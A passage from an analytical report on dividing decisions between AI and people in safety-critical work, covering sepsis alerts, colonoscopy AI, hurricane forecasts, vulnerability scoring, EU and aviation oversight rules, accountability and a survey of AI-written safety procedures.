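Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

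With the AI on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The data fit either of two explanations. The doctors' own skill may have dropped so far that the AI couldn't make up the loss. In that case, as Budzyń and colleagues argue, earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors' skill may not have changed much. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any loss was mainly in the less serious growths.

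A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study's researchers included developers of the AI system.

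A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, it raises the detection rate while making the examination worse at finding dangerous growths, because the rate counts a tiny adenoma and a dangerous one equally. However, the study did not randomise its patients, and a large cancer is hard to miss with or without AI, so it seems at least as likely that the rooms received different patients.

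Loss of skill could also affect the MASAI result. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so the same people produced the results in both columns of the table. If working with AI had made them less careful in sessions without it, the comparison would make the AI look better than it is. The trial has no figures from before the radiologists began using AI that could rule this out.

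### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. Early antibiotics improve the chances of survival, so many hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk from electronic records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the best-known outside test, published in 2021, found that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Sánchez gives the model's AUC as 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

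One cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion. An alert that arrives after the doctor has noticed the problem adds another alarm but doesn't help detect sepsis. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but 63% when it had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% when it had only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

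Epic brought out a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version at all four health systems. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

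| Health system | Threshold score (out of 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

A score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. When the model correctly identified sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians. These figures exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

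### Alarm load

An alert that is right 13% of the time can still be worth answering. Under the threshold formula, a bedside check is justified if missing a case of sepsis is at least seven times as bad as making a needless check, and most people would say it is far worse than that. But that calculation treats each alert separately, and the software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes.

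Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much this matters at three hospitals near Boston. They ran the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays and hid its scores from the staff. When they counted each stay once, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for every correct one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. The count by stay also favours the software, because patients without sepsis often went home within hours and had little time to set off a false alarm.

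Hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the alert load, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the silence then covers the hours when a warning would be most useful. The loss on a ward may be smaller, since this analysis counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even if it leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

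### Why TREWS did better

A system called TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a much better record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it caught 82% of sepsis cases at five hospitals and that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At the clinicians' request, the version in the study raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble appeared. The clinicians thus accepted that some alerts would come later so that fewer would be false.

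Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the TREWS alerts, 73% within three hours. The commentary on algorithms that fail patients reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If staff respond to correct and false alerts at the same rate, then of 100 patients with sepsis, the first Epic model would flag 33 and staff would acknowledge about four of the alerts. TREWS would flag 82, and staff would evaluate about 73. This is only a rough comparison, because the figures come from different hospitals and acknowledging an alert isn't the same as treating a patient, but it shows that the response can matter more than the detector. If staff had answered 89% of the Epic alerts, they would have responded to alerts for 29 of the 100 patients instead of four, with the same software.

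The commentary credits the involvement of nurses and doctors in designing TREWS, but the two systems also differed in their training data, their definitions of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. People may also have responded to TREWS alerts more often because they were right more often.

The evidence that TREWS saves lives is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the main study, published in 2022, hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't, according to the commentary *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Nobody assigned patients at random, although the commentary calls the study a trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision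 Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, classes it as a non-randomised cohort. Clinicians may respond slowly when a case is puzzling or a ward is overstretched, and either could itself raise the risk of death. Every patient in the comparison also had an alert, so the study can't show whether having the system reduces deaths.

The same review found two randomised trials of sepsis alerts. In one, with 598 patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In the other trial, at a hospital in Thailand, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median wait fell by only four minutes.

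Studies that report larger benefits have weaker designs. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had alerts. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a system that alerts nurses. The death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after it was introduced, but other improvements in care could have contributed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured what happened in clinical use.

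As with mammograms, clinicians who respond to an alert first repeat the machine's task by deciding whether the patient has sepsis. They then weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. These studies measure the alerts and the speed of the response, but none separately measures how well clinicians weighed those harms.

### Hurricane forecasts and warnings

In hurricane forecasting, more people share the decisions. At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters compare several computer models, write an official forecast of a storm's path and strength, and issue warnings. Other computer models estimate how far inland the sea will flood. State and local officials then decide whether to order people to leave.

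The center has used AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, since June 2025. A town with a single bridge to the mainland has to start evacuating long before a town with three motorways, so a reliable forecast that comes a day earlier is especially valuable to it. The two towns could therefore be right to set different probability thresholds for acting on the same forecast.

In the 2025 season, the model also predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts did. The forecasters could see the model's output, so combining it with other models and their own judgement seems to have made the path forecasts worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where the AI was better than the people.

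However, forecasters have good reasons not to copy one model. The best model in one season may still fail on an unusual storm, and nobody knows in advance which storm that will be. A season also has few storms, so one or two bad forecasts can change the averages a great deal.

This is evidence for letting AI estimate where a storm will go. The comparison scored only where the storms went, so it doesn't show whether people are better at turning a forecast into a warning. To test that, researchers would have to compare the center's warnings with those from a fixed rule applied to the model's output, and count both the places that needed a warning but got none and the places that got a needless one.

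### Ranking software flaws

Computer security has two public tools that closely match the proposed split. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates, for each published software flaw, the probability that attackers will use it somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores daily. EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would cause.

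Organisations can use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, to decide how urgently to fix a flaw. They work through a decision tree, checking whether attackers are already using the flaw or a method has been published, whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, and whether the attack could be automated. They also consider what a successful attack would do to people's safety and to the organisation's main work. The answers lead to one of four actions, from leaving the flaw alone to fixing it immediately. A hospital might find the same flaw in a drug pump and in the screen that displays the canteen menu. EPSS would give both the same probability, but a hospital using SSVC would fix the pump first.

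SSVC doesn't multiply scores. As with the car industry's lookup table, people decide beforehand which action to take for each combination of answers. SSVC still sorts risks into broad categories, so, like a risk matrix, it can treat quite different risks the same way.

One SSVC question is whether attackers are using a flaw now, while EPSS forecasts whether they will, so an organisation that uses both has to decide how high a forecast must be to change its answer to that question. An EPSS score also covers attacks anywhere in the world. The risk is lower than the score implies for a company whose system has no connection to the internet, and may be higher for a bank that criminals particularly want to rob.

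Public databases listed more than 40,000 new software flaws in 2025, far more than any organisation could assess by hand. AI tools that find flaws are likely to increase that number.

A surge in reported flaws could make EPSS harder to use even if attackers kept exploiting the same share of them. If the number of flaws doubled, an equally accurate model would give twice as many correct warnings and twice as many needless ones. A team that could barely keep up before would have to find more staff, or raise its threshold and accept more missed attacks. If the share of flaws exploited also changed, the model's probabilities would be wrong until someone corrected them.

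People can keep up with their part of the work because what an attack on the drug pump would do to patients depends mainly on the pump and much less on which flaw the attacker used. The hospital can judge the consequences once for each kind of equipment and let software apply that judgement to every new flaw. People need to judge again when the hospital buys new equipment or starts to use the old equipment differently. Having people state their values in advance and a machine apply them is probably the only arrangement that could work with tens of thousands of flaws a year.

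Deciding what to fix first helps little if no fix exists. EPSS also scores only published flaws, so it gives no probability for a flaw that a researcher has reported privately and the maintainer has not yet dealt with. An attacker with a similar AI tool might find the same flaw before the fix is ready.

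## What rules require and what surveys of practice find

Most of the organisations described so far chose for themselves how to share work with AI, but regulators have begun to limit that choice. Their rules seldom distinguish between likelihood and consequences. They mostly require that a person can overrule the AI, and they differ in how much credit a company gets for having such a person.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

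The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A gas company's leak detector would probably be one, because the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of gas. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

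- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

None of these abilities is specific to judging consequences. A gas company could let software estimate the chance of a leak, predict how many homes it would endanger, apply a threshold and close the valve, as long as an operator could understand, override and stop the software. Article 14 therefore gives a person a veto over the decision. The justification for the veto is human ability, because the article's stated aim is to reduce risks that remain after other safeguards, and a person can do so only by noticing something those safeguards missed.

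A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing and border control. Even this rule only requires the two people to repeat the machine's detection, not to weigh the consequences of acting on it.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is weak. Suppliers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong output, though a supplier could do this by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

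As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private gas company that installs a detector in 2026 and never redesigns it might never have to meet Article 14.

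The amendment also narrows "safety component" to components whose stated purpose, according to the supplier, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software intended only to assist users or improve performance doesn't qualify. A vendor who sold leak-detection software purely as a way to save gas might therefore avoid the duties. So might the vendor of a tool that helps engineers draft hazard analyses, even though a plant could lack an alarm it needs if a hazard is left out of the draft.

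### Levels of AI in aviation

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, classifies systems by how people and AI work together. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Don't interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Decide |
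| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Work with the AI and oversee it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | May be elsewhere or absent |

The proposed split would fall under EASA's Level 1, but so would a system that also predicted the consequences and recommended an action. Like the four stages of automation, EASA's levels separate analysis from decisions but don't separate likelihood from consequences.

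EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing misjudged pilots' ability when it assumed they would quickly recognise an MCAS failure. For advanced automation, EASA also suggests asking who remains responsible for the decision. This question of accountability still needs an answer when nobody is at the controls.

EASA does not assume that a human will always make the decision. Its June draft guidance (EASA, 2026) extends to Level 3, including operations with no human user present. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is more cautious. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their decisions. A pilot who can't tell why a system recommends a descent has little basis for overruling it.

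The levels are guidance so far. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. Under the Digital Omnibus, EU aviation rules for AI safety components must take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

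### Credit for a human check

In aviation, EASA says that a tool may not need formal approval, which it calls qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

US law on medical software follows similar reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so can make the diagnosis or treatment decision without relying mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads mammograms remains a regulated device even if radiologists carefully check its results.

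Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave how to meet those duties to later guidance.

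The Commission's approach is safer where the human check is weak. If Siddique is right about the competence shadow, for example, engineers who have read an AI draft of a hazard analysis can't verify it independently. They would have to list the hazards themselves before reading the draft, and the company would lose most of the time it hoped to save. But an engineer can check a calculation by repeating it, without imagining what is missing.

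None of these authorities reserves the prediction of consequences for people.

### Who answers for a decision

There is an argument for human control that would hold even if AI judged consequences better than people do. It rests on accountability, and a group at the University of York sets out the ideas behind it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility:

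- Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome.
- Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job.
- Legal responsibility includes having to pay compensation or face punishment.
- Moral responsibility means being answerable, so that other people can properly ask for a justification.

A person can be answerable for an action without being to blame, because they may have had good reasons for it. In this account, an AI system can cause harm but cannot be morally answerable for it, because it has no agency.

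Suppose an AI system judged the consequences of gas leaks better than any engineer, but kept a leaking line running and a family died. The relatives could reasonably ask why anyone had accepted that risk. The software might generate a fluent explanation, but it would have no duty to give them one and would face no consequences if the explanation were bad. If someone must have a duty to explain decisions that put lives at risk, people have to remain in charge of those decisions.

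This argument doesn't require a person to decide at every alarm. A director who approved the detector and its threshold can answer for every shutdown that follows. Having an operator decide each time could provide the same accountability with worse results, especially if the operator often dismisses alarms on hunches.

Accountability does not justify assigning likelihood to machines and consequences to humans either. The relatives could also ask why the company trusted the detector's probability, and someone has to answer for that too. The argument supports human responsibility for the whole arrangement, including the parts a machine carries out.

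Some philosophers doubt that gaps in responsibility are always bad. Ryan and colleagues cite Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, who note that such a gap could spare individuals unfair blame and that handing decisions to AI can relieve people of a burden. Ryan and colleagues reply that clear responsibilities also protect people from unfair blame and help everyone learn from accidents. They mention a proposal to program AI systems to be responsible themselves, but say nobody knows a practical way to do it.

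Legitimacy, or who has the right to decide, is a separate ground. The director can explain the threshold to people who live beside the pipeline, but that doesn't mean they agreed to it. An elected council or a public regulator has a stronger claim to decide how much risk a town should accept. Article 14 and EASA's levels don't settle this, because they cover control of the system and barely address whose values should set its threshold.

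### Blame without control

Keeping a person in charge can also go wrong by giving the company someone to blame. Ryan and colleagues describe how an operator can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a machine's output without having produced it or understood it well enough to prevent the harm. A doctor may be blamed for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. A formal right to override the software can make the doctor's position worse, since a lawyer can ask why the doctor didn't use it.

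In one of the paper's two worked examples, a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which ran the test. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that depended on the long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge had warned against.

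The operator is also the easiest person to identify after an accident. Developers, data suppliers, managers and regulators all contribute to an AI system, and it can be hard to say which of them caused a failure. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

Their remedy is to draw the responsibilities as a diagram before the system goes into use. Each link shows that a particular person, institution or AI system is responsible, in one of the four senses, for a decision, an action or an omission. The diagram becomes part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. For the pipeline, it might show that the operator must reject unreliable alarms, but that nobody is responsible for telling the operator how often the detector is wrong. The company could correct this before an accident.

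Ryan and colleagues also cite an argument that clinical AI should provide information rather than decisions. This resembles the proposed split, but a doctor who receives only a probability is still exposed if the probability is wrong and the doctor had no way to tell.

The objection adds a condition to the accountability argument, which otherwise still holds. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to make a different one.

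### A procedure for overruling the machine

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do it. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person who approves every output contributes nothing, even with all the abilities that Article 14 lists.

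One of their examples is a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in CT scans of the head. The AI marks suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the marks, reads the scan and decides on treatment. Oversight of this work then has three layers:

1. **Real time.** Someone can accept a single output, change it or override it before it causes harm. A radiologist might correct an error in an AI-written report on one patient, for instance.
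2. **Systemic.** A senior radiologist audits past decisions, with software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. Developers can then recalibrate or retrain the system, and managers can change how staff use it.
3. **Compliance.** A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties, and can use patients' reports to require retraining.

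The hospital also has to give staff time to review the AI's output and give front-line radiologists a way to reach the senior radiologist. At Marshall, the terminal operator who suspected a leak could speak up but had no authority to stop the restart.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. People may only take over when the AI fails, they may also catch its errors, or they may work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. For the third aim, an overseer has to leave correct outputs alone as well as fix wrong ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the overseer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

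e × c > (1 − e) × w

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the overseer corrects 60% of them, oversight reduces the total number of errors only if the overseer wrongly overturns fewer than about 3% of the correct outputs. If the AI improves until only 1% of outputs are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An overseer who mainly prevents missed bleeds could exceed these limits and still be worth having.

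The layers also suggest where a value judgement belongs. A pipeline operator could override one alarm because a crew is venting gas beside the sensor. Engineers and managers could review several months of alarms before deciding whether to change the threshold. They would have more evidence than the operator and no emergency to handle, and the operator would be less likely to be blamed for a trade-off someone else chose.

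### What workers report about AI-written safety documents

The Institute for Work & Health's *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (2025) reports that a quarter of the safety professionals sampled in Ontario and British Columbia said their organisations used AI for health and safety. Large organisations and highly hazardous ones were the most likely to use it. A survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells safety software, and the US National Safety Council found that most safety professionals thought their organisations were ready to use AI across their safety systems. It also found concern about relying on AI too much.

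The most detailed figures on AI-written documents come from a survey by TRADESAFE, a US supplier of workplace safety equipment. In September 2026 the company polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It published the results on 6 October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026). The fullest account, Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), doesn't report whether anyone else helped pay for the survey or how TRADESAFE recruited the workers, who may therefore not be typical of their industries. TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in employers worrying about safety.

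Of the 399 workers who knew something about how their employer produced safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them. Thirty-six percent of workers had seen an AI-generated document with a fault such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing step. Twenty percent had seen an adverse outcome that they linked to such an error:

| Outcome | Share of workers |
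|---|---|
| Near miss | 11% |
| Minor injury | 7% |
| Failed inspection | 6% |
| Damage to equipment or property | 5% |
| Serious injury | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 20% because some workers reported several outcomes. If the shares are of all 514 workers, about 15 people reported a serious injury and about 103 reported any adverse outcome. Those 103 equal about half the number who said their employer used AI for these documents (about 203), which seems very high. Some workers may have been thinking of earlier jobs, or may have blamed the document for an accident with several causes.

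A worker can report such an outcome only if they know that AI helped write the document, notice the error and conclude that it contributed to the accident. Several people may report the same accident, while errors that nobody noticed go uncounted. The published figures also don't include a comparable rate for documents written without AI, which can be vague or out of date too. The survey is therefore evidence that workers see faulty AI-written instructions and believe some have caused harm, but it can't show that AI has made workplaces more dangerous. An employer could test that more directly by asking qualified staff to check a mix of AI-drafted and human-written procedures without telling them which are which.

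Workers in different roles gave very different answers about whether anyone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use:

| Role | Share reporting independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Front-line workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Herbert Post, a TRADESAFE vice president, suggests that leaders may assume checks take place that workers never see. The low figure for safety professionals is the most worrying, because they would normally do or arrange the checking. But some of them may check drafts themselves and not count that as an independent check, and the published results don't include the number of safety professionals who took part. The disagreement matters for rules like EASA's, which may exempt a tool if someone verifies its output, because an authority that asked only a company's leaders could get a much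 more reassuring answer than one that asked its safety staff.

EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) inverts some of these results. For example, it reports that 82% of workers say their workplace has no formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Human Resources Director reports that 18% say their workplace has one, and the remaining 82% may include people who don't know whether it does.

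In a small experiment on blame, TRADESAFE also showed each worker a faulty safety procedure and varied at random whether a person had written it, AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it with no review. When the procedure led to a serious injury, 49% of workers blamed company leadership or the safety department if the procedure was human-written, 39% if it was a reviewed AI draft and 56% if it was an unreviewed one. With about 170 workers in each group, the gap between the two AI versions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other gaps could be.

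Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the unreviewed draft, so these workers did not treat that employee as a liability sink. Review lowered the blame on leaders and the safety department by 17 percentage points. The published results don't show who was blamed instead, though the reviewer is an obvious candidate.
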